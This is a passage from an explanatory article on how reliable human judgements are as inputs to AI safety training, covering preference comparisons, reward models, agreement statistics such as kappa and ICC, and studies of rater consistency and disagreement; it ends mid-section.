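# How reliable are human safety judgements in the loop? Consistency, reasons, framing, fatigue and the cost of time

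## What people are asked to judge, and what would make their answers reliable

A human in the loop is a person whose answers an AI system needs, either while engineers train it or before it acts. Several methods for making AI systems safe depend on such people because nobody has managed to write a complete rule for what counts as unsafe. Most drivers can see that a car is about to leave the road, but few could specify the distance from the kerb, the speed and the bend at which the danger starts. So engineers collect people's judgements of particular cases and let a machine-learning system generalise from them. The result is a safety specification, which is whatever defines unsafe behaviour for the system. It can be a written rule, a constraint on the system's actions or a score learned from examples.

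Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave an early statement of the worry that people may not be reliable judges. They argued that if people always answered questions about their values reliably, the only remaining doubt would be about the machine learning. They did not expect this, because people have biases, lack expert knowledge on many questions, and cannot do the computation some problems require, and because the right answer to some questions differs between communities. Their essay was mostly about a more ambitious scheme in which two AI systems debate and a person picks the winner, but the question of whether people are good enough judges also applies to simpler tasks. They thought answering it would take experiments on people.

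### Comparing, explaining and blocking

People do three rather different jobs in these systems.

One kind of judgement is a comparison. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of short video clips of the agent and asked which was better. Each clip lasted one to two seconds and came from a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states and actions. People could pick either clip, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Contractors with no special knowledge read one or two sentences about the task and then answered several hundred to several thousand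 of these queries. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning.

A preference alone doesn't show why the person chose. Someone may reject a clip because the car was slow or because it was in the grass, and a safety specification should treat those reasons very differently. People are therefore also asked to give a reason, such as "this clip is unsafe", which changes the label used in training.

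People who block an agent's actions have to judge each one before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame while an agent played an Atari video game, which they slowed down to make this possible. The person replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers did this for 4.5 hours per game, then a classifier learned to imitate their decisions and took over. People who approve a software agent's actions one at a time do much the same job today, though they often approve out of habit.

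An overseer deciding whether to block an action must predict what will happen, whereas someone making a comparison judges what has already happened on the screen. Saunders and colleagues deliberately made the prediction easy by using only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can still prevent, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. A missed block is also more serious than a wrong comparison, which is one label among hundreds, because it lets a catastrophe happen immediately and gives the classifier a wrong example to learn from.

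### A worked case: the car that should stay on the road

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) combines comparing and explaining in a simple setting. The goal is for a car in a racing game to cover as much track as possible while staying off the grass and the kerb. The agent starts without a reward function, a simulator or any information about which states are unsafe.

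The work goes in four steps.

1. The researchers played 600 episodes of the game, mostly driving safely and sometimes badly, and trained a world model on the recordings. This is a learned simulator: given the current picture and an action, it predicts the next picture.
2. A person drove inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys for 10 episodes of about 30 seconds each, going into the grass deliberately now and then. No real car (here, no car in the original game) came to any harm.
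3. The software cut those drives into clips of 20 steps, drew 500 pairs at random and put them to a person.
4. A reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour so as to reproduce the person's answers, then guided the car in the original game.

For each pair of clips, the person first says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person then says which is better or that they are equally good. If only one is safe, the program automatically records it as the better clip. If neither is safe, the program records a tie, so a long excursion across the grass counts the same as a brief one. A query is called critical if at least one clip contains an unsafe state.

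The person can replay the clips or skip the pair. Skipping is for images that the learned simulator has garbled and for pairs that are hard to compare, such as one car returning from the grass to the road while the other drives off the road. Both are unsafe, yet calling them equal seems wrong and might mislead the reward model. The rule is reasonable, but it removes many of the hard cases from the training data.

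In a harder version of the game, which adds potholes and other cars, the person names the most serious thing that went wrong in either clip, then says which clip is better.

### From answers to a score

Five hundred answers don't tell a car how to steer. They have to become a score for any situation the car might meet, and both Christiano and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model for this, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The reward model gives every step of a clip a reward. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

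$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the first clip's rewards sum to 2 and the second's to 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$, or 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the gap in their points.

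Training runs this in the opposite direction. The answers are known, the rewards are not, and the computer adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the answers. For one query the misfit is

$$-\left[\mu \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-\mu)\log P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the label: 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if the second, 0.5 for a tie. In the example, an answer of "first" costs 0.31 and an answer of "second" costs 1.31, so a surprising answer pulls harder on the rewards than an expected one.

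In the car study, the controller uses the result directly to choose actions, so the labels determine what the car treats as dangerous. The controller runs 15 possible sequences of actions in the learned simulator, adds up the predicted rewards of each, carries out the first four steps of the sequence with the highest total, and plans again.

The formula allows for some inconsistency, since a 73% chance of one answer leaves a 27% chance of the other. That allowance shrinks as the difference between the clips grows, but people also make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was chosen at random. Half of random answers would be right, so this amounts to one wrong answer in twenty on pairs where the choice is obvious.

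### Consistent, shared, accurate, valid

"Reliable" can mean several things, and people run them together all the time. The car study makes it easy to keep them apart.

- Consistency (or response stability): the same person, shown the same clips again, gives the same answer.
- Agreement: different people give the same answer.
- Accuracy: the answer matches the facts. The person said the car stayed on the road, and it did.
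- Validity: the answer measures what the engineers wanted to know. They may want to know whether the driving is safe, while the person reports only whether the wheels are on tarmac in this clip.

A person can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a study counts the kerb as unsafe, but a labeller has been mistakenly told that it is part of the road. The labeller will call the same kerb-clipping car safe all ten times it is shown. A second labeller given the same briefing will agree with the first, and both will be wrong.

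Validity is harder to check than consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on training language models from human feedback, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each may answer very consistently, so repeating the questions will never reveal that they are measuring different things. Irving and Askell had a related problem when they tested a debate on a point of theoretical computer science, with one debater lying. The layperson judging it misunderstood what the question was and therefore believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

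Checking whether a judgement is accurate requires a fact to compare it with, and often there isn't one. The original racing game has a built-in score that penalises driving on grass, but Kazantzidis and colleagues could not use it to mark people's answers, because the clips came from a learned simulator that the score does not carry over to. They could only see how the car drove after training. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, so an overseer can fail to notice a catastrophe but can't be wrong about what counts as one. Irving and Askell wanted a more demanding standard, the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think. Nobody can observe that answer. For experiments, they recommended starting with questions where the experimenters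 know the truth and the judge does not.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a labeller gets each safe-or-unsafe call right 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent slips, such as glancing away or pressing the wrong key. If the labeller judges the same item three times, the majority answer is right 97% of the time. With five judgements, it is right 99% of the time. Mistakes like these are random error, and taking the majority of more answers reduces it.

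A labeller who mistakes the kerb for road makes a systematic error, so a hundred repetitions give the same wrong answer, which then looks very certain. Majority voting can reduce accuracy. If people are right only 40% of the time on some type of question, the majority of three independent voters is right 35% of the time. Irving and Askell cite the theorem behind this, Condorcet's jury theorem, as a reason for caution about simply adding judges.

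Whether an error is systematic can depend on what the engineers repeat. If one labeller is lenient about the kerb and another is strict, asking the lenient one again won't correct the leniency, but averaging in the answers of twenty more people may. If the instructions caused the leniency, adding people won't help either.

The coin-toss allowance in the method of Christiano and colleagues deals only with random error. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the usual practice more generally treats error as random. It assumes that people have a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling people who disagree recovers the truth. They accept that this works tolerably when everyone understands the criterion the same way, holds a settled view and answers through an interface that doesn't distort it, because disagreement is then mostly random. When those conditions don't hold, a reward model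 may learn the effect of wording or presentation order as if it were something people value. They therefore propose repeating items in a later session, rewording them, shuffling their order, and comparing how different people use the same criterion across several items.

### Why 90% agreement can be worse than chance

When danger is rare, the percentage of clips on which two people give the same answer is close to useless as a measure of agreement.

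Say two raters each call 5 clips in 100 unsafe, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Only one table fits those numbers:

| | B says safe | B says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A says safe** | 90 | 5 |
| **A says unsafe** | 5 | 0 |

Our raters did not flag any of the same clips as unsafe. Two people who flagged 5% of clips at random, without watching them, would both say "safe" on $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of clips and both say "unsafe" on $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$. Their total agreement would be 90.5%, slightly higher than our raters' agreement.

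Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) \approx -0.05$. Had the two raters had four of their five unsafe clips in common, raw agreement would have risen only from 90% to 98%, but kappa would have gone from −0.05 to 0.79. (A common scale reads 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. The cut-offs are a matter of taste, and related statistics exist for more than two raters.)

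*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reanalyses a yes-or-no judgement that two examiners made on 60 eyes. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), both saying yes for 52 and no for one, but kappa was 0.18. If those 53 agreements had been split 27 to 26 between yes and no, the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.77.

Some statisticians blame kappa for such results. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* treats high agreement with a low or negative kappa as a paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa calculates chance agreement as though raters always guess, so two experts get no credit for correctly seeing that nearly every case is harmless. This objection is fair when it takes skill to judge a clip safe, but weaker when the purpose is to find the unsafe clips.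 In the eye study, for example, the examiners agreed on only one of the eight eyes that at least one of them had put in the rare category. The best practice is to publish the full table next to any summary figure.

An agreement figure also depends on the mix of clips people judged. The driver in the car study went into the grass on purpose, so danger was not rare in those clips. A person who watches a well-behaved agent for hours sees danger much less often.

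### The argument for relying on people

The case for building a safety specification on human answers comes down to seven premises.

1. A person's judgement of safety is stable.
2. Other people share it.
3. The reasons people give are true: the stated reason is the one that decided the choice.
4. The question does not alter the judgement. The same facts in other words, or on another screen, would get the same answer.
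5. The judgement holds over a long session.
6. Engineers can afford enough answers.
7. The errors that remain do no serious harm to what the system learns.

If all seven hold, engineers can rely on what the system has learned about safety, at least in situations like the ones people judged.

Not every method needs every premise. A system that collects only comparisons doesn't need people to give their true reasons, while one that relies on a person to block actions needs that person to be as alert in the fourth hour as in the first. The premises also affect one another. Unstable answers matter little if the instability is random and the answers are quick enough to repeat, but repeating them makes the session longer, and people may become less attentive as it goes on.

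Labellers who share a blind spot could satisfy the first five premises and still be wrong. Their judgements would be stable, unanimous, sincere, and unaffected by wording or fatigue. Only the last premise covers accuracy and validity, so it has to address shared mistakes as well as isolated ones.

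## Does one person give the same answer twice?

The first of the seven premises, that a person's judgement of safety is stable, is the easiest to check. Researchers only have to ask the same person the same question again, so they don't need a second judge or a known right answer.

### Repeats and circles

The obvious test is to show someone the same two clips a second time, ideally days later and with left and right swapped so that they don't recognise the pair. If the question comes up many times, response stability is the share of showings on which the person gave their own most common answer:

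$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{showings on which the person gave their usual answer}}{\text{all showings of that question to that person}}.$$

Someone who picks the same clip eight times out of ten is 80% stable. With two options, the figure can't fall below 50%, and someone choosing by coin toss would average 62% over ten showings, since one side usually comes up more often than the other.

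Some studies instead report how often a second answer matched the first, which gives a lower number for the same behaviour. A person who gives their usual answer with probability $p$ each time will give the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.88$ that is 0.79, so "88% stable" and "79% the same on repeat" can describe the same person.

The other test looks for circles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Take three clips of a car:

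| Clip | Speed | Distance from the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 km/h | 0.5 m |
| B | 60 km/h | 0.7 m |
| C | 50 km/h | 0.9 m |

The labeller prefers fast driving as long as the car stays well away from the edge. A 20 cm difference is hard to see in a small video, so A and B look equally safe and the labeller picks A, which is faster. The labeller picks B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 40 cm, which the labeller notices, and the labeller picks C because A looks too close to the edge.

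This labeller would get a perfect score on the repeat test, but no set of rewards can reproduce the answers. A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Given one answer per pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best by giving all three clips the same reward and predicting 50% every time, which loses the labeller's view that A is too close to the edge. The result is worse if the labeller sees only close pairs such as A–B and B–C, because the model then ranks A highest and nothing in the data contradicts that ranking.

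Ordinary mistakes also produce circles. A person with a settled order who gets one answer in ten wrong will produce a circle in 9% of triples, and someone who answers at random will produce one in 25%. An occasional circle therefore adds little to what we already learn from repeated questions. But a circle that recurs in the same direction every time suggests a rule like the labeller's.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

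The best data on repeated questions come from far outside robotics. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. People could do up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled.

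Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 finished at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. Each saw every repeated comparison at least six times. On average they departed from their own usual answer on 6% to 20% of showings, depending on the comparison. They were steadiest on two comparisons where seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more when the features split evenly, two against two or four against four. (People who come back for a third session may well be more conscientious than those who don't, so the true rates could be higher.)

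An earlier project by some of the same researchers asked fewer people more often. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. In the larger study, three repeated comparisons had an answer that nearly everyone agreed on, and people were 99.0% to 99.6% stable on these. On three controversial ones they were 85.8% to 87.9% stable, with individuals ranging from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six. In the smaller study, the comparisons meant to be controversial came out at 89.7% to 95.3%. (The abstract says that people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial comparisons, which is more than these figures imply.)

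Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it on fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one controversial comparison. Discarding suspiciously fast answers, a common way to clean such data, would therefore miss most of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and people were less stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal (the correlation between the size of the gap and stability was 0.43). The number of features to compare doesn't fully explain the instability, because one of the easy comparisons differed on all five features, as did the three controversial ones.

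Keswani and colleagues found the same link with difficulty. People who considered more features were also less stable, as were, to some extent, people who took longer. The researchers conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it is related to how people deliberate. The link with difficulty is poor evidence for that conclusion, because a person with fixed values and random noise would also change their answers most often on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

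If driving clips work the same way, people will give very consistent answers about a car in the middle of the grass and inconsistent answers about a car near the kerb. That inconsistency matters because the cases near the kerb determine where the system draws the line between safe and unsafe.

People with unstable judgements are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well the models from successive sessions agreed. They compared 147 people whose repeated answers and session models were both stable with 153 people for whom both were unstable. Neural networks that were each trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the error rate was 5 points higher. Some of that gap is unavoidable.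 If a person departs from their usual answer a fifth of the time, a program that has learned the usual answer perfectly will still be wrong a fifth of the time.

### The same robot clip, twice

In the kidney studies, laypeople made moral choices about written profiles. Very few researchers have shown the same person the same robot behaviour twice and published the result.

*FARPLS* (2024) is the most direct study, in which 42 people compared videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. Each judged 115 pairs, ten of which were repeats. Half the participants used a plain interface with two videos side by side, much like the one Christiano and colleagues used, and they repeated their answer 79% of the time. The other half did so 89% of the time. Their interface had buttons that jumped to key moments such as collisions, charts of unusual features, a planned order of pairs, and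 messages that praised consistent answers or suggested a rest. Because these additions were tested together, we can't tell which of them helped.

If we treat the task as a two-way choice, a 79% match rate corresponds to about 88% stability, close to the figures for controversial kidney decisions. But *FARPLS* repeated items within a single session, where labelling took an average of 23 minutes in the plain condition, so people may have remembered some of their answers. A gap of several days could well give a lower figure.

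In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues used scores instead of comparisons, asking raters to watch four-second simulations of a robot moving through a room with people in it and rate its behaviour from 0 to 100. Four raters each scored 200 clips a second time. On whether the robot disturbed anyone, their agreement with themselves was 0.81 to 0.88, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. When they also had to consider whether the robot was heading efficiently for its goal, agreement fell for all four, to between 0.71 and 0.76. Adding a second consideration made people less consistent, as in the kidney studies. Some of the consistency came from the instructions, which told raters to give 0 to any robot that hit a wall or an object.

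For cars there is one very small study, *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020). Four people gave positive or negative feedback when a simulated car changed lanes or stayed in its lane. The researchers called feedback inconsistent if someone reacted the same way to both actions in the same traffic. By that standard the four were consistent 89%, 86.7%, 78.7% and 44% of the time, and the researchers dropped the last person's data. The test only works if exactly one of the two actions is right. A driver who thinks both are fine will fail it without contradicting themselves. The 44% score is also so low that this person may have understood the question differently.

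Live feedback seems even less consistent. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored agents as the agents played three games, and the same person sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour. *Pref-GUIDE* presents this as strong evidence of inconsistency, though the scores may also differ because people react a second or two late.

Results from different conditions are hard to interpret unless people also repeat their judgements under the same conditions. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of robot paths on three different displays. People's answers on any two displays matched only 67% to 69% of the time. Nobody saw a pair twice on the same display, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement the displays caused. If people's answers would have matched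 only 79% of the time on the same display, as in *FARPLS*, ordinary inconsistency would account for most of the disagreement.

Circular preferences, where someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, have had even less attention. Keswani and colleagues didn't test for them, and their design would make that difficult because, apart from the repeats, each comparison used freshly generated patients. The *FARPLS* data could show whether they occur in judgements of robot clips. Each person judged 105 different pairs drawn from only 30 recordings, so if the pairs were chosen at random, each person will have judged all three pairs in about 56 sets of three recordings. The study's consistency score counts only the repeats.

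*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on language processing, which depends heavily on human labels, and found a similar gap to the one in robotics. Researchers often report whether labellers agree with each other but rarely whether they agree with themselves. In the paper's own experiments on four language tasks, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

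Comparisons of chatbot answers, now a very common kind of human feedback, may be less consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, so the researchers decided to test models only on the strong preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found more consistent ratings. People rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and no rating moved by more than one point. On a safety scale, a one-point move can still turn a "safe" into an "unsafe" if it crosses the line between them.

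### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people sometimes have no underlying preference, whereas we have so far assumed that they do and that their answers scatter around it. They draw on Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many of his respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

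Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers people give in training data into four categories (the driving examples are added here):

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it. Asked to choose between two clips of a car in the middle of an empty straight road, a labeller picks one because the form requires it. They would discard such answers or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference comes into being when someone asks the question, out of whatever considerations are on the person's mind. A labeller who has just watched a crash may choose the slower car, and an hour later the faster one. It carries some information, but needs a better question and a cautious reading.
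- A measurement artefact comes from the process of asking, for instance when a labeller misreads the instructions. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the labellers.
- A genuine preference reflects something the person values, even if they haven't fully made up their mind. A labeller who rejects wheels on the grass whenever they appear has one.

Each consistency test targets a different problem. Repeating a question later should reveal non-attitudes, where people answer without having a real opinion. Rewording it should reveal constructed preferences, which people form only when asked. Shuffling the options identifies people who take the first acceptable one to save effort, and comparing answers across related questions identifies people who interpret a word like "helpful" in their own way.

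Ghafouri and colleagues tried the scheme on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a person had rated the same exchange more than once and their ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences.

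Those percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in general, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with. The sorting is also somewhat circular. The researchers classed an inconsistency as a non-attitude, rather than a constructed preference, if they judged from the content that it gave no one a reason to prefer anything. That definition nearly guarantees their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude.

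Still, the "Hello" ratings are hard to explain as a considered view of anything. A "don't know" option is an easy remedy, and adding one to surveys changes the pattern of answers a great deal, according to the research they cite. Christiano and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues both included one. De Heuvel and colleagues made people choose before they could go on, so any non-attitudes there look just like preferences.

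Inconsistent raters matter more if their scores also tend to be higher or lower than other raters'. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared view, removing those raters would not shift the average this way.

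The data don't establish that the consistent raters are right and everyone else is too lenient. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A rater who objects to every request that mentions a chemical will also be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way produces a better reward model. But the 18.6% does show that deciding whose answers to keep, which may look like routine data cleaning, can change what a system learns to call harmful.

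### A lean, a coin toss or a change of mind

Inconsistent answers can still help train a reward model. Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this weak preference corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The inconsistency makes it possible to estimate the size of the difference. If the person chose A every time, the formula would fit better and better as the difference grew, so the answers would put no upper limit on it.

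Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for genuinely constructed preferences. But they object that the same 75% can come from someone who leans towards A or someone who always chooses the clip on the left and happened to see A there three times in four. A model that only counts answers would learn the same thing from both people.

Telling a weak preference from no preference also takes more repeats than anyone is likely to pay for. Someone who answers at random between two options gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, and someone who favours one option 75% of the time does so 62.5% of the time, so one repeat barely separates them. Showing the item ten times helps, but still doesn't separate them reliably. The person with the preference will give the same answer at least eight times in about 53% of cases, and the person answering at random will do so in 11%.

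People also change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. Imagine a labeller who lets kerb-clipping pass (A) in the first five showings of a clip, then notices that the car nearly spins each time and rejects it (B) in the next five. The labeller's answers are AAAAABBBBB, while someone tossing a coin might produce ABBABAABBA. Both have a response stability of 50%, the lowest possible, though the first labeller was never careless and has become a better judge. The order of the answers distinguishes the two. If five As and five Bs came in random order, they would fall into two blocks less than 1% of the time.

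Keswani and colleagues found some signs of real drift. The models they fitted to a person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). For people who were unstable on both measures, prediction errors also grew with the number of questions since training in three tests out of four, which steady random noise wouldn't cause. But fitted models can differ even when the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues checked theirs by simulating a person who follows a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to this person's different sessions agreed only about 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. For real people in the larger study the figure was 80% to 83%, so more than half of the apparent change came from the method's limitations.

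The people with stable answers in Keswani and colleagues' study tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking less care, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they really cared about, which would favour the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues think that researchers will have to ask people why they changed.

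A person's answers can change in a patterned way without getting better. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label what each episode did in the story, then repeat the task weeks or months later. The expert put the divisions in much the same places (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the labels tended to shift by one step, so that a phase of the story began slightly earlier or later. The study had only one reader, who had also invented the labels, and Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it. Still, the result suggests that someone might reliably see when a car starts to drift but judge that it becomes unsafe a little earlier one month and a little later the next.

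These distinctions matter when engineers use self-agreement to decide how much weight to give each person's answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) combines people's choices of what a robot should do, giving more weight to people who repeat their own answers. This reduces the influence of people who click at random, but also of the labeller who noticed the car nearly spinning. A labeller who has called the kerb safe every time gets full weight.

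## Do different people agree on what is unsafe?

A lenient labeller and a strict one can each be consistent over time and still disagree. A system trained on their labels has to match one of them or fall in between. People who argue for relying on human judgement assume that such disagreement is uncommon because people share an idea of what is unsafe.

### Three ways to disagree about one clip

Suppose a car takes a bend with two wheels close to the kerb, and only one of two labellers calls the clip unsafe.

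- One of them may have slipped. The wheels touched the kerb for a moment while that labeller was looking at something else.
- They may read the criterion differently. Both saw the wheels touch, but the instructions said "stay on the road", and one of them counts the kerb as road.
- They may accept different amounts of risk. Both saw the wheels stay 10 cm inside the kerb and both understand the rule, but one thinks 10 cm is too little at that speed.

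Only the slip is clearly an error, and the labeller would probably correct it if they saw the clip again. If the instructions don't mention the kerb, neither labeller has misread them. Two careful drivers can also disagree about 10 cm without either being mistaken.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction and suggest a different remedy for each cause: training and quality control where people get the task wrong, clearer wording where the rule is ambiguous, and deliberation about whose view should count where values differ. They looked for these causes in DICES, a collection of 350 conversations with a chatbot. For each conversation, 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe. A language model tagged each conversation with features, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing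 the subject. The researchers then fitted simple rules that predicted each person's "unsafe" answers from combinations of features, and compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some people misunderstood the task and called a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were meant to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were. Oesterling and colleagues admit that unclear wording and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between people's values. Deciding whether a chatbot must contradict a user who thinks the earth is flat, for example, would clarify the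 instructions but also require such a choice.

### Two labellers and 600 pairs of clips

In the car-racing study, Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second person answer all 600 queries for the version of their method that asks whether each clip is safe. This labeller understood the protocol as well as the first but was free to decide debatable cases. Both people skipped 172 of the pairs. The other 428 came out like this:

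| | Same answer | Different answers | Only one person skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical queries** (at least one clip unsafe) | 287 | 6 | 32 | 325 |
| **Other queries** | 75 | 22 | 6 | 103 |

The published disagreement rates, which leave out every skip, are 6 out of 293 (2%) on critical queries and 22 out of 97 (23%) on the others. Chance can't explain much of the agreement. If the three possible answers (first clip, second clip, tie) were equally common, those rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.97 and 0.66. The labellers agreed much more about danger than about which of two safe clips showed the better driving, which is encouraging if the main aim is to learn about danger.

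But a skip is also a judgement, and on 32 critical queries one person gave a definite answer while the other thought that nobody should record one. If we count such cases as disagreements, the disagreement rate becomes 12% (38 out of 325) for critical queries and 27% (28 out of 103) for other queries. The rate for other queries is then a little over twice the rate for critical ones, down from eleven times.

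The 12% is probably too high as a measure of disagreement about safety, since some one-sided skips happened because only one person found a garbled picture too bad to judge. The 2% is too low because it covers only pairs that both people found clear enough to answer. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the labellers could have skipped even the six pairs on which they openly disagreed. Sorting the queries also raises a small problem, because to call a query critical, someone has to decide that one of its clips is unsafe, and two labellers may disagree about that.

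Apart from the garbled clips, most of the disputes were about the edge of the road. In some clips the car veered slightly towards the grass and quickly corrected, cut a bend close to the kerb, or came only partly back onto the road. In others it zigzagged or made an awkward manoeuvre. A few of the critical disagreements were simple oversights, but in borderline cases the second labeller seems to have mostly chosen "safe", while the first chose "unsafe" or skipped the clip. This consistent lean towards "safe" was enough to make the trained car drive slightly closer to the edge.

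With only two labellers, we can't tell which of them was unusual. A third might have agreed with either, and another pair might have disagreed more or agreed completely.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Driving on grass is a simple danger to judge. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied a much more complex case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asking three certified psychiatrists to judge chatbot replies to people in distress. The researchers wrote the prompts, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them, and collected 90 replies from each of four language models. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on examples. Each then scored all 360 replies alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

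To measure agreement, the study uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between replies}}{\text{variance between replies} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{remaining variance}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the raters gave identical scores, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Agreement on the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises reliability, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

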